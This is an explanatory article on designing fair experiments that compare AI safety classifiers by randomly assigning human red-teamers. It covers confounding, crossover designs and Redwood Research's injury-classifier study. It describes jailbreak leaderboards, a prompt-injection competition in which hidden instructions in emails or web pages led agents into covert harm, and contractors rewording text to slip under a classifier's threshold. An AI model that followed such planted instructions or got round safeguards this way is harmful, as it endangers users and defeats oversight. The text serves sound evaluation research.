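# Randomised assignment of human red-teamers to safety classifiers for fair comparison

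## Why comparing safety classifiers needs an experiment

A safety classifier is a model that scores a text for harm and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. The text may be a user's request to a chatbot or the reply the chatbot is about to send. AI companies use these classifiers to stop their systems from helping people do things like make a biological weapon.

Safety classifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier blocks, such as a nursing student's question about overdoses. A false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. Suppose a classifier scores texts from 0 to 1 and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless questions. If the threshold is low enough, the classifier blocks everything. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues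 (2025) call this the simplest defence, perfectly secure and useless. They therefore propose measuring both the share of attackers who fail and the share of legitimate users who complete a whole session without being blocked.

False positives are fairly easy to count because ordinary traffic supplies plenty of harmless texts, but false negatives are harder because the users of most concern are actively looking for them. A classifier that misses one harmful text in ten thousand on an average day may still fail every time against somebody who has worked out how to phrase the request. Developers therefore use red-teamers, people they pay or invite to make a defence fail. A "defence" here is either a classifier or a whole system that a classifier protects. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the AI company Anthropic recruited outsiders through HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward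 people for reporting flaws. Its follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gave red-teamers access to the protected model and eight forbidden questions, and asked for a universal jailbreak, which is a single strategy that draws detailed answers to all eight. Participants also reported how long they had spent on it.

An attack counts as a break if it passes the defence and checking confirms that it is a real failure. Researchers usually measure a defence's strength by time per break (total working time divided by the number of breaks) or by attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts that end in a break or the share of assigned tasks that do. Both figures depend on who is attacking as well as on the defence, which makes it hard to compare defences.

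### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

One way to compare defences is to keep red-teamers out of it. The researcher assembles a set of attacks, runs the same set on every defence and counts the failures. FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, did this in July 2026 with four leading models. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks per model. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. (A universal jailbreak here had to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.)

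In a test of this kind, the gap between 448 and zero can't be due to a better team having attacked Grok. But both of the models that held scored zero, so the test can't show which would last longer against a person who watches an attack fail and changes it. Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimal standard, a list of attacks that a leading model should withstand, and it cautions that meeting the standard does not make a model secure. How high the scores are also depends on who put the attacks together. FAR.AI's paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares the expert-guided attacks with random search over the same pool of techniques, and the experts had a higher average success rate against every model. However, the experts mostly exploited the same weak points more successfully. For the two models that broke, success rates by domain ranked almost identically under both methods.

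A fixed set of attacks may also not be equally hard for every defence. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an AI system trained to attack other models, reports that attacks found against one defender do not always work on others. The most detailed evidence comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make the agent do harm without showing it. The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks, unchanged, on all 13 models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Whoever composes the set can therefore change the result substantially by choosing which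 models the attacks come from.

Replay also changed the models' ranking. In the live competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model by a wide margin, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding. Under replay, 45% of attempts succeeded against it, fewer than against Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) or Nova 1 Premier (51%). Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest both times, so the top of the ranking looks fairly reliable and the rest less so.

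In an adaptive attack the red-teamer sees the result and tries again. Pfister and colleagues argue that this is the realistic case, and that many attacks in public benchmarks are ones that developers already block easily, which makes defences look better than they are. Adaptive testing brings the people back in, however, and people respond to what they meet. OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* (2026) had 127 remote workers refine their attacks on three defences:

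| Defence | Average attempts per task | Tasks ending in success | Attempts ending in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R, a hardened variant | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The paper takes the higher number of attempts as a sign that red-teamers put more effort into the harder systems. Some of the increase may have occurred because people who have already succeeded have less reason to continue. Either way, how much each defence was attacked depended partly on the defence itself, which cannot happen with a fixed set of attacks.

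### How a weaker classifier can look stronger

Suppose a company wants to compare classifier A with classifier B. In an eight-hour day, a skilled red-teamer can break A eight times or B four times, while a newcomer can break A twice or B once. Both groups therefore break A twice as often as B.

The company tested A in the spring, when it had just begun hiring, with one skilled red-teamer and nine newcomers. By the autumn it had replaced most of the newcomers, and it tested B with nine skilled red-teamers and one newcomer. Each person worked one day, so each classifier faced 80 hours of attack.

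| | Breaks of A | Time per break, A | Breaks of B | Time per break, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 26 | 3.1 hours | 37 | 2.2 hours |
| Five skilled and five new red-teamers on each | 50 | 1.6 hours | 25 | 3.2 hours |

By the company's figures, classifier A is about 40% better than B, but with the same mix of red-teamers on each, B takes twice as long to break as A. The company's ranking is wrong because the two classifiers faced different mixes of red-teamers, not because anyone cheated or miscounted. A larger test with the same imbalance would have given the same wrong answer with more confidence.

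Differences in skill this large are plausible. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that people in open competitions range from highly skilled to largely inexperienced, so an average over them can mislead. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, one participant contributed an entire family of near-identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Participants could switch freely between models, which appeared under random names. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that effort was uneven and that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. They still attribute the ranking to the models, partly because most models drew similar numbers of attackers (130 to 160). This is somewhat reassuring, but the totals do not show whether the few most influential people spent their time on the same models.

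### Confounding, random assignment and the quantity to estimate

Statisticians call this problem confounding. Another factor, here skill, differs between the groups and also affects the outcome, so its effect mixes with the effect of the defence.

A little notation makes this exact. Write $Y_i(d)$ for the outcome that red-teamer $i$ would get against defence $d$, for example the number of breaks in an eight-hour day. Each red-teamer has two such outcomes, $Y_i(A)$ and $Y_i(B)$, whether or not anyone ever observes them. A comparison of the two classifiers should estimate the average difference

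$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_i(A) - Y_i(B)\,]$$

over a stated population of red-teamers, all with the same budget of time and resources. In words: how much would the result change if the same people, equally equipped, attacked B instead of A?

The company's test did not estimate this. It compared the average of $Y_i(A)$ among the people who attacked A, which was 2.6 breaks a day, with the average of $Y_i(B)$ among the people who attacked B, which was 3.7. The difference of −1.1 has two parts. The spring team would have made 1.3 breaks a day against B, so A was easier for them to break, by 1.3 breaks a day. The remaining −2.4 is what the gap between the spring and autumn teams would have been if both had attacked B. It reflects a difference between the teams rather than the classifiers, and it is large enough to reverse the sign of the comparison.

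Random assignment removes that second part on average. The researcher takes one pool of red-teamers and randomly assigns each person to a defence, usually by computer, regardless of their preferences or when they were hired. Skilled people therefore don't systematically end up on one side, and the same is true of people with traits that nobody thought to measure. A random split can still be lopsided. If the company shuffled five skilled red-teamers and five newcomers into two teams of five, four or all five of the skilled people would land on the same team about one time in five. Unlike with confounding, the researcher can calculate how often such splits will occur, include this in the margin of error, and shrink that margin by recruiting more people.

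$\Delta$ also depends on the stated population. In the example, it is 4 breaks a day for skilled red-teamers, 1 for newcomers and 2.5 for an even mix. A randomised test with newcomers would correctly estimate $\Delta$ for newcomers but might badly underestimate what an expert can do.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) illustrate the general point with a clinical trial. Doctors who compare two treatments use the survival rates in the trial to estimate survival under each treatment in the wider population of patients. More data would not fix a study that compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Giving one team of red-teamers ten hours and another team two is much the same error. Chouldechova and colleagues think many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid in this way,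 even before considering sampling error, and they set out conditions for a valid comparison.

### The AISI comparison of two systems

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a prominent comparison in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Expert red-teamers tested two leading systems, released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. The report does not say that red-teamers were randomly assigned to systems.

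AISI presents this as evidence of significant progress in safeguards, and points to the extra layers of protection that several companies had added. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release of 18 December 2025, goes further, calling the change a "roughly 40-fold improvement", which attributes all of it to the safeguards.

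The main reason for doubt is that, by AISI's own description, the 10 minutes for the earlier system went on finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, while the 7 hours for the later system went on developing a new attack. The 7 hours therefore included the work of discovering a weakness, which other people had already done for the earlier system. This counts partly against the earlier system, since a developer ought to block published attacks. But the result also depends on what happened to be public on the day of the test. A single post describing a weakness in the later system could have cut the 7 hours to minutes without any change in its safeguards.

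The attackers may have differed too. AISI withholds the methods of its high-risk evaluations to prevent misuse, so a reader cannot check whether the same experts attacked both systems, what they expected to find, or how much practice they gained in between. A more practised team should have been faster on the second system, in which case the true gap would be larger than 40. The tested systems may also have differed from the public ones, since AISI notes that it sometimes received models before release or with different safeguards. And with only one time for each system, a reader cannot tell how much a second expert's time would have differed from the first's.

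I would not conclude from this that the safeguards stood still.

The later system resisted published attacks and forced experts to invent a new one, so it was very probably harder to break. How much harder is less certain, and AISI does not present the figure of 40 as a measure of that. The report's stated purpose is to illustrate trends without comparing specific models, and it does not name the systems or their developers.

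Testing effort can also change between releases. OpenAI describes its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release, with over 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. Differences in the number of flaws found in successive OpenAI models would therefore partly reflect how much testing each model received.

Random assignment determines who attacks which defence, but the researcher still has several choices to make. Each red-teamer can attack one defence only (a parallel design) or several in turn (a crossover design). In a crossover design, tricks learned on one defence may carry over to the next. Working time and pay need to be equal across defences. The researcher also has to decide whether, and in how much detail, to tell red-teamers which defence they are attacking, and to tell the same to the labellers who judge whether an attack is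 a real failure. Finally, the researcher has to decide what counts as a break and how to estimate the difference between defences and its uncertainty. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, faced these choices in 2022 when it had red-teamers attack a classifier built to detect injuries in fiction.

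## The 2022 injury-classifier experiment

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes Redwood Research's attempt to build a classifier that would almost never miss an injury to a character in fan fiction. These injuries were a mild stand-in for the catastrophic failures of some future AI system. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of the project's workers, gave the target as 99.999% reliability. The classifiers were small even for 2022, and their performance is now mostly of historical interest. The experiment that compared them remains more useful because the team randomly assigned red-teamers to the classifiers.

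### The task and the four classifiers

The system read three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth that did not add an injury. A language model fine-tuned on fan fiction proposed the sentence, and the classifier scored it. If the score was above the threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another.

Redwood defined an injury as any harm to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an injury from earlier in the story was worse than the reader would have expected. No computer program can check a definition like this, so the team needed people to judge the texts. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told the podcast host Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that this made the task more realistic, since researchers will eventually have to deal with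 failures that nobody can define formally.

The team first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 story snippets that contractors had labelled. It then ran three rounds of adversarial training, collecting texts that fooled a classifier and training a new classifier on them. In the first round, contractors wrote stories by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a story if its score fell below 0.05 and they believed it still contained an injury. In the second round, GPT-3, a much larger language model, reworded those stories, and people checked which versions still contained an injury. In the third round, contractors rewrote violent snippets with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. They could click on a word to see plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score.

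| Classifier | Attack data added | Snippets added |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 0 |
| +manual | Stories that contractors wrote by hand | 1,492 |
| +paraphrases | GPT-3's rewordings of those stories | 12,514 |
| +tool-assisted | Contractors' rewrites with the editing tool | 4,904 |

Each classifier also kept the attack data from the rows above it. To keep the training sets the same size, the team removed one ordinary snippet for every attack snippet it added. Attack data made up about 11% of the final classifier's training set. The team set each classifier's threshold so that filtering barely affected the quality of the stories. At those thresholds, all four classifiers blocked roughly a quarter of harmless snippets.

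### Why ordinary stories could not separate the classifiers

As the simplest comparison, the team ran the four classifiers on 100,033 new snippets of ordinary stories and counted the injuries each one missed. Of the 2,447 snippets that contained an injury, the +manual classifier missed three and the others missed two each.

These differences are too small to show which classifier was better. If adversarial training had halved the rate of misses, the expected number would have fallen from two to one, which is indistinguishable from luck. A test set ten times as large would have allowed a comparison of about 20 misses with about 10, but people would have had to label a million snippets, each at least twice. The nine misses also came from only four snippets, one of which all four classifiers missed. Redwood considered just one of the four snippets clearly injurious, so a slightly different reading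 of the definition could have changed the ranking.

Even this large sample covered a fairly narrow range of injuries. Because of an early mistake in sorting the data, the language model had trained mostly on stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler agreed with Filan that this may have made the test less informative.

Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the baseline system by random sampling would mean labelling about 30,000 examples, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor with the editing tool could find one for about $8. The two costs aren't directly comparable, since contractors could write sentences that the language model would almost never have produced. But unlike random sampling, the attacks gave the team enough failures to compare the classifiers.

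### How Redwood assigned the contractors

Redwood already had a crude comparison from collecting its training data. Partway through the third round, it replaced the classifier under attack with a stronger one, and the time per successful rewrite rose from 13 minutes to 22. This comparison has the same weakness as the company's spring and autumn tests, because the contractors were changing too. Labellers confirmed an injury in 40% of submitted rewrites at the start of the round and in 70% by the end. More practised contractors were therefore attacking the stronger classifier, so the increase in time probably understated how much harder it was to break.

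For the final comparison, the team used a procedure that separated the classifiers from the calendar:

1. Each contractor received the four classifiers in a random order and moved to a new one each working day.
2. Contractors clocked in and out, so the team knew how long they had spent on each classifier.
3. They worked with the editing tool, which showed the current classifier's score as they made changes. They did not know which of the four classifiers they were attacking.
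4. The tool accepted a rewrite only if that day's classifier let it through.
5. Two other contractors judged whether the rewrite really contained an injury, and a third settled any disagreement.
6. The team collected 14 days of data, so that each contractor spent at least three days on each classifier.

The team then calculated the time per break for each classifier. They rightly included the time contractors spent on failed rewrites, since a classifier that wastes an attacker's time is harder to break.

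In this crossover design, each contractor attacked all four classifiers in one-day spells. A skilled contractor lowered the time per break for all four, so no classifier could look weak just because the best contractors were assigned to it. The random order kept practice from systematically biasing the comparison. If everyone had started with the baseline and finished with the +tool-assisted classifier, the contractors would have been most experienced when they reached the classifier with the most training, and its advantage would have looked smaller than it was.

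Fourteen days do not divide evenly by four, so a contractor who worked every day would have spent four days on each of two classifiers and three on each of the other two. This matters little, because the result is a rate and the random order did not systematically give any classifier the extra days. The team equalised time instead of the number of snippets because contractors might differ in which classifiers they found hard. Working on one classifier for a whole day also gave contractors a chance to learn tricks specific to it.

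The paper's main text does not give the number of contractors who took part, but its other figures allow a rough guess. Contractors produced 1,584 rewrites in this test, and labellers judged 84% of them injurious, or about 1,330 breaks. At 13 to 26 minutes per break, the range reported below, the test took between about 290 and 580 hours. That would be three to six people working eight-hour days, or more people working shorter ones. The number of contractors matters because even a large set of rewrites may reflect the habits of only a few people.

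### Time per break

Contractors using the editing tool took 13 minutes on average to break the baseline classifier and 26 minutes to break the final one. The two classifiers trained in between had intermediate times, with the later one taking longer to break. Ziegler and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which contractors attacked the baseline and final classifiers without the tool.

| | Baseline (95% interval) | Final classifier (95% interval) | Ratio |
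|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool, randomised comparison | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) | 2.0 |
| Without the tool, smaller experiment | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.5) |

Only the top row comes from the comparison with daily random assignment. The paper's description of the smaller experiment omits how the team assigned contractors, so the bottom row deserves less weight, even though the two ratios agree well.

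The doubling is hard to attribute to chance, because the intervals in the top row are far apart and the same people attacked both classifiers during the same period. But the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. The team computed them by repeatedly drawing random samples from the rewrite attempts and recalculating the average. This treats attempts as unrelated, although several attempts by one person on one day are likely to have a lot in common. The method also cannot measure how much the result would change with different contractors.

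The final classifier had an obvious advantage because it had trained on rewrites made with the same tool that contractors used to test it. The middle two classifiers, +manual and +paraphrases, had never trained on such rewrites, but they still took longer to break than the baseline. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the different attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses. This is probably right, though all of the attack data ultimately came from contractors trying to lower the score of the same sort of classifier on the same sort of story.

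How much the tool helped is less certain than how much the training helped. Going by the table, the tool made contractors about 1.5 times as fast against the baseline and 1.7 times as fast against the final classifier. But Redwood had already published the 13- and 26-minute figures before it announced the smaller experiment, so these ratios seem to compare results from different experiments.

### Replaying the breaks on the other classifiers

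The team used the 1,584 rewrites to compare the classifiers in a second way. They sorted the confirmed breaks into four sets by which classifier the contractor had been attacking, then ran every set through every classifier.

Let $r_{jk}$ be the share of breaks found against classifier $j$ that also get past classifier $k$. $r_{jj}$ is always 1, because the tool accepted a rewrite only if it got past the classifier under attack. A classifier's result on its own set is therefore uninformative, and including it in an average would be misleading. The useful comparison is between $r_{jk}$ and $r_{kj}$. These should be about the same if the two classifiers are equally strong but have different weak points, and would be very different if one has all the other's weaknesses and more.

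Redwood found that the final classifier blocked most of the attacks that had broken the earlier ones, while attacks that had broken the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Across the whole matrix, excluding each classifier's own set of attacks, classifiers with more adversarial training let through a smaller share of attacks. The team inferred that training had removed weaknesses without adding many new ones, and that most of the final classifier's remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

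Contractors could submit a rewrite as soon as its score fell below the threshold, so many of the breaks must have only just passed. A different classifier would block some of those even if it was no stronger. This could account for part of the final classifier's success against attacks on the baseline, but it can't explain why attacks on the final classifier worked so well against the baseline.

The replayed attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition showed the same kind of asymmetry. But replay can only reuse attacks that somebody has already found. Ziegler told Filan that Redwood's contractors relied on a handful of strategies and that there were almost certainly others that would have worked.

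### The figures that changed

An earlier abstract of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, still on the website of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, says that adversarial training tripled the time per break without the tool, while the final paper says it doubled. Both versions report that the time with the tool doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes.

The earlier abstract does not give the times behind the tripling, so its source is unclear. The interval in the final paper, 1.5 to 3.5, does not rule out a tripling. The experiment without the tool was too small to distinguish a doubling from a tripling. Both versions report the same result for the randomised comparison.

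Redwood's estimate of how much the tool helped fell by more. In an informal first test, one contractor attacked a classifier trained on the manual and paraphrased examples. With the tool, the contractor found a break every 20 minutes. Without it, they found the work much more frustrating and produced one break in three and a half hours, about a tenfold difference. In the later experiment, the measured difference was less than twofold.

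One break is very little to base an average on. If breaks occur at a steady rate, one break in 210 minutes is compatible with a true average of as little as 38 minutes between breaks. The contractor may also have been unusually dependent on the tool, or discouraged after losing it. Either would matter less in a test with more people and more breaks.

### What Redwood later qualified

As early as August 2022, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had made some progress against the kinds of attack it trained on but probably little against others, and adversarial training had not measurably improved reliability on ordinary stories.

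He went further the next month in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a retrospective he posted under his username, dmz (2022). He wrote that Redwood's original announcement was too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. Redwood added a note to the announcement saying so. The project had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and it fell well short.

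The retrospective gives new reasons for doubting that the final classifier was robust. After the paper came out, a member of the team used the editing tool to write a passage containing an obvious and gruesome death. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, below its threshold of 0.18%. Finding the passage took about 40 minutes, which is not comparable with the contractors' average of 26 minutes because it is a single time from a researcher deliberately looking for an extreme case. But the passage does show that the average can hide very serious failures, because most of the contractors' breaks were borderline. dmz does not blame the contractors for this. Redwood had told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury vague.

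The team also found that the classifier had learned surprisingly little from the attack data. At a threshold of 50%, it would have let through more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites, although labellers had judged about two thirds of them injurious. Any protection it offered against these rewrites depended on a much lower threshold of around 0.2%. According to the retrospective, the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 attack examples.

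dmz suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the editing tool's output. The classifier could then have become wary of that particular style of text without getting any better at noticing injuries elsewhere. Redwood had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, so contractors could keep using the same simple tactics. More frequent retraining might have forced them to find new ones.

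The randomised comparison still shows that contractors with the editing tool needed about twice as long to break the final classifier as the baseline, and random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the contractors caused this. But if the suspicion about telltale signs is right, the factor of two applies only to one tool and one group's tactics, and an attacker with a different approach might have found the two classifiers about equally easy to break. Random assignment can't rule this out, because every contractor in the comparison used the same tool.

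The retrospective does not treat the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in the training process could explain the weak results. Redwood's next step was to study adversarial training on simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically, which would give results much faster than working with contractors.

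## Assigning red-teamers to systems

The best schedule for who attacks which defence, and when, depends largely on how many red-teamers there are and how long they will stay. Redwood could have every contractor attack all four classifiers because it had the same people for 14 working days. A public game has thousands of players who may stay for ten minutes, and a company testing against biological misuse may have six experts for two days each.

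### Letting red-teamers choose

The easiest option is to let red-teamers choose which systems to attack, as in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. This is good for finding flaws because people spend their time where they expect to succeed, but the same tendency makes comparisons between defences unreliable. Red-teamers who want a quick reward will concentrate on the defence that breaks first. The most skilled may prefer the defence that nobody has broken, which would make it look weaker than it is.

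Recording everyone's hours does not fix this. Comparing only people who attacked both defences helps, but they still chose when to switch, and many will have switched because they were stuck.

### Parallel designs

According to *Experimental designs for small randomised clinical trials*, a parallel design (one defence per person) is possible in almost any situation but needs more participants than other designs. Nobody can carry a trick from one defence to another, and people who can spare only an hour can still take part. However, differences in skill between red-teamers add noise to the comparison.

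An early example is *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), in which Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested whether questions written to fool a model make better training data than ordinary questions. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool the language model BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or questions with no model to fool. The three groups, 741 people in all, worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and each group wrote about 50,000 questions. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000, including pilot studies.

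Every worker earned $0.75 for a set of five questions. Those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. The two adversarial groups, BERT and ELECTRA, worked on the same terms, but they differed from the ordinary group in both pay and task, so the study cannot separate the effects of pay and task.

The sizes of Kaushik and colleagues' datasets allow a rough comparison of BERT and ELECTRA, though the study was not designed to rank them. About 13,600 questions fooled BERT and 17,500 fooled ELECTRA, or roughly 27% and 35% of the questions each group wrote. These percentages are approximate, partly because some answers will have been counted as wrong only because the worker had marked the wrong answer. ELECTRA seems to have done worse under attack even though it had been slightly more accurate on ordinary questions, with 74.2% of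 its answers exactly right against 73.1% for BERT.

Random assignment protects a comparison only if the researcher keeps everyone's work in it. Kaushik and colleagues made two training sets of equal size from each adversarial group's questions. One contained only the questions that had fooled the model, and the other was a random sample of everything the group had written about the same passages. Only the random sample can be fairly compared with ordinary questions on those passages, because the questions in the other set were selected after the result was known. Models trained on the random sample usually did better than models trained on the questions that had fooled the model. On a collection of 12 outside datasets, models trained on ordinary questions tended to do best.

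The study's quality control may have caused a smaller problem of the same kind. The researchers discarded everything a worker had written if at least 20% of that worker's checked questions were invalid. The rule is sensible, but they applied it after assignment. People trying to trick a model are probably more likely to write unanswerable questions, so the rule may have removed more people from the adversarial groups than from the ordinary one.

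### The variance of the estimated difference

According to *Crossover Designs*, a lesson from a Penn State statistics course, each participant in a crossover serves as their own control, so the researcher may need fewer people for the same precision.

The size of the saving depends on how much people differ. Candel (2018), in *Maximin Efficiencies under Treatment-Dependent Costs and Outcome Variances*, compares the designs using a model that separates variation between people from variation within one person. In a simplified version, the time per break for red-teamer $i$ in spell $j$, working on defence $d$, is

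$$y_{ij} = \mu_d + \pi_j + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_d$ is the average time for the defence, and $\pi_j$ is the effect of working in the first or second spell. The term $u_i$ is how much slower or faster this person is than average, with standard deviation $\sigma_b$ (between people). The term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining variation between spells for the same person, with standard deviation $\sigma_w$ (within a person).

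Suppose $n$ people work two spells each. In the parallel design, half of them spend both spells on A and the other half spend both on B. Averaging a person's two spells halves the within-person variance but leaves $u_i$ untouched, so the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\text{Var}_{\text{parallel}} = \frac{4}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\right)$$

In the crossover design, everyone spends one spell on each defence, and half of them start with A. Subtracting a person's time on A from their time on B cancels $u_i$, which leaves

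$$\text{Var}_{\text{crossover}} = \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{n}$$

With 12 red-teamers and a standard deviation of 10 minutes between people and 6 minutes within a person, the parallel design has a variance of $\frac{4}{12}(100 + 18) = 39.3$ and a standard error of about 6.3 minutes. If there is no carry-over, the crossover design has a variance of $\frac{2 \times 36}{12} = 6$ and a standard error of about 2.4 minutes.

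With so few people, a 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 2.2 standard errors, which is 14 minutes for the parallel design and 5.5 for the crossover. If B really took 10 minutes longer to break than A, the crossover would almost always detect the difference, but the parallel design usually would not. A parallel design would need about 80 people to match the crossover's precision.

In the parallel design, a second spell with the same person adds little precision. An exercise sheet from the University of Manchester (2015) treats a parallel trial as the first period of a crossover. With one spell each, the standard error for the same 12 people would be 6.7 minutes, so the second spell lowers it by only 0.4 minutes. This is because more time with the same person can't show whether that person is unusually skilled. If a researcher using a parallel design has 24 spells to assign, 24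 people working one spell each would give a standard error of 4.8 minutes, much lower than with 12 people working two each.

The parallel design's variance is $1 + 2\sigma_b^2/\sigma_w^2$ times the crossover design's, or about 6.6 times in this example. If everyone were equally skilled, the two designs would be equally precise. Candel reports that differences between people account for more than 30% of the variance in most crossover trials. At 30%, the ratio would be 1.9. In this example they account for 74%, so the ratio of 6.6 is fairly favourable to the crossover.

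*Cross-over trials*, a University of York teaching page, describes a medical trial in which patients differed greatly from one another. Twelve patients took the drug pronethalol for one period and a placebo for another, and the researchers counted each patient's angina attacks. One patient had 323 attacks on the placebo and 348 on the drug, while another had two on the placebo and none on the drug. Eleven of the 12 had more attacks on the placebo. Comparing each patient's attacks on the drug with their own attacks on the placebo gave a P value of 0.006, meaning that a result this strong would be very unlikely if the drug did nothing. Treating the same numbers as two separate groups of patients gave a P value of 0.4, which is no evidence of an effect.

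Part of the crossover's advantage comes from using each person twice. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* notes that a crossover can in theory match a parallel trial with half the participants, and with even fewer when results vary less within one person than between people.

Cost can favour the parallel design, but probably not often in red-teaming. In Candel's calculations, the crossover is almost always the most efficient when the two treatments cost the same. A parallel design can be more efficient when one treatment is much more expensive and treating people costs more than recruiting them. Most of the cost of a spell is the red-teamer's time, which costs the same whichever defence they attack. Recruiting and vetting a suitable expert is also expensive, which is another reason to use each expert more than once.

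The stronger objection to a crossover is carry-over. Penn State warns against the design when the first treatment might cure the patient, since the second would then have nothing to treat. Similarly, a red-teamer who discovers a trick that works on every defence can't unlearn it before testing the next system.

If carry-over rules out a crossover, the researcher can still reduce noise in a parallel design. One way is to give everyone a short practice task, pair people with similar scores and randomly assign the members of each pair to different defences. If the practice score accounted for half of the variance between people, the standard error in the example would fall from 6.3 minutes to about 4.8. The practice target should be unlike the defences in the comparison, or the practice will teach people how to break them.

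### Random and balanced orders

Practice and fatigue make the order of a crossover matter, and with four defences there are 24 possible orders. The researcher can draw one at random for each person, as Redwood did, or use a small set of orders that balance one another:

| | Spell 1 | Spell 2 | Spell 3 | Spell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
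| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each defence appears once in every position, so if everyone gets faster by the same amount, all four defences benefit equally. Each defence also immediately follows every other exactly once. With 12 red-teamers, three would work through each order. The researcher should still randomise who gets which order and which defence is called A.

A set of orders can balance positions without balancing which defence follows which. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* gives the example of ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Every defence again appears once in each position, but B always comes right after A unless it is first. If attacking A teaches red-teamers something useful against B, B will look weaker than it is, and no other defence will be affected in this way because only B comes right after A.

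A balanced set of this kind needs as many orders as there are defences when that number is even, and usually twice as many when it is odd, so four defences need four orders and three need six. Penn State also describes a five-period version (ABDCC, BCADD, CDBAA and DACBB) that repeats the last treatment, so that each treatment follows itself as well as every other. This fits a five-day working week, although each person spends two days on one defence and one day on each of the others.

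Random orders produce the same balance on average, but a small test can easily be unbalanced. If 12 people each receive a random order of four defences, the chance that every defence goes first exactly three times is only about 2%. About one time in eight, at least one defence won't be anybody's first target.

Suppose everyone's time per break falls by four minutes with each new spell. With the same 6-minute variation within a person, assigning 12 people to random orders would give a standard error of 3.2 minutes for the difference between two defences. Assigning three of them to each balanced order would reduce it to 2.4 minutes, because the practice effect cancels exactly. With random orders, estimating the practice effect and subtracting it can remove much of the gap between these standard errors, and with a hundred people little of the gap would remain.

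Random orders also work with any number of people, and a late arrival simply draws another order. A balanced set of orders stays balanced only if everyone finishes. On a forum for people who run drug trials, in a thread called *Efficiency of higher-order designs*, one consultant recalls small studies in which dropouts left some of the two-treatment comparisons extremely uneven or impossible to make. This is only an anecdote, but losing one of three people on an order is clearly serious. Balanced orders are the better choice for a small team of paid red-teamers who will probably all finish, while random orders are good enough and much simpler for a large and unreliable crowd.

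Balancing the order of testing only ensures that each defence immediately follows the same set of other defences. It does not remove carry-over, so a trick that a red-teamer learned in the first period and used in the third can still distort the result.

### When nobody can attack everything

A full crossover is impractical when there are many defences or each person has little time. Nobody is likely to spend a day on each of 13 models, for example. In an incomplete block design, each person attacks only some of the defences, and the researcher chooses the combinations so that every pair of defences is assigned to the same number of people.

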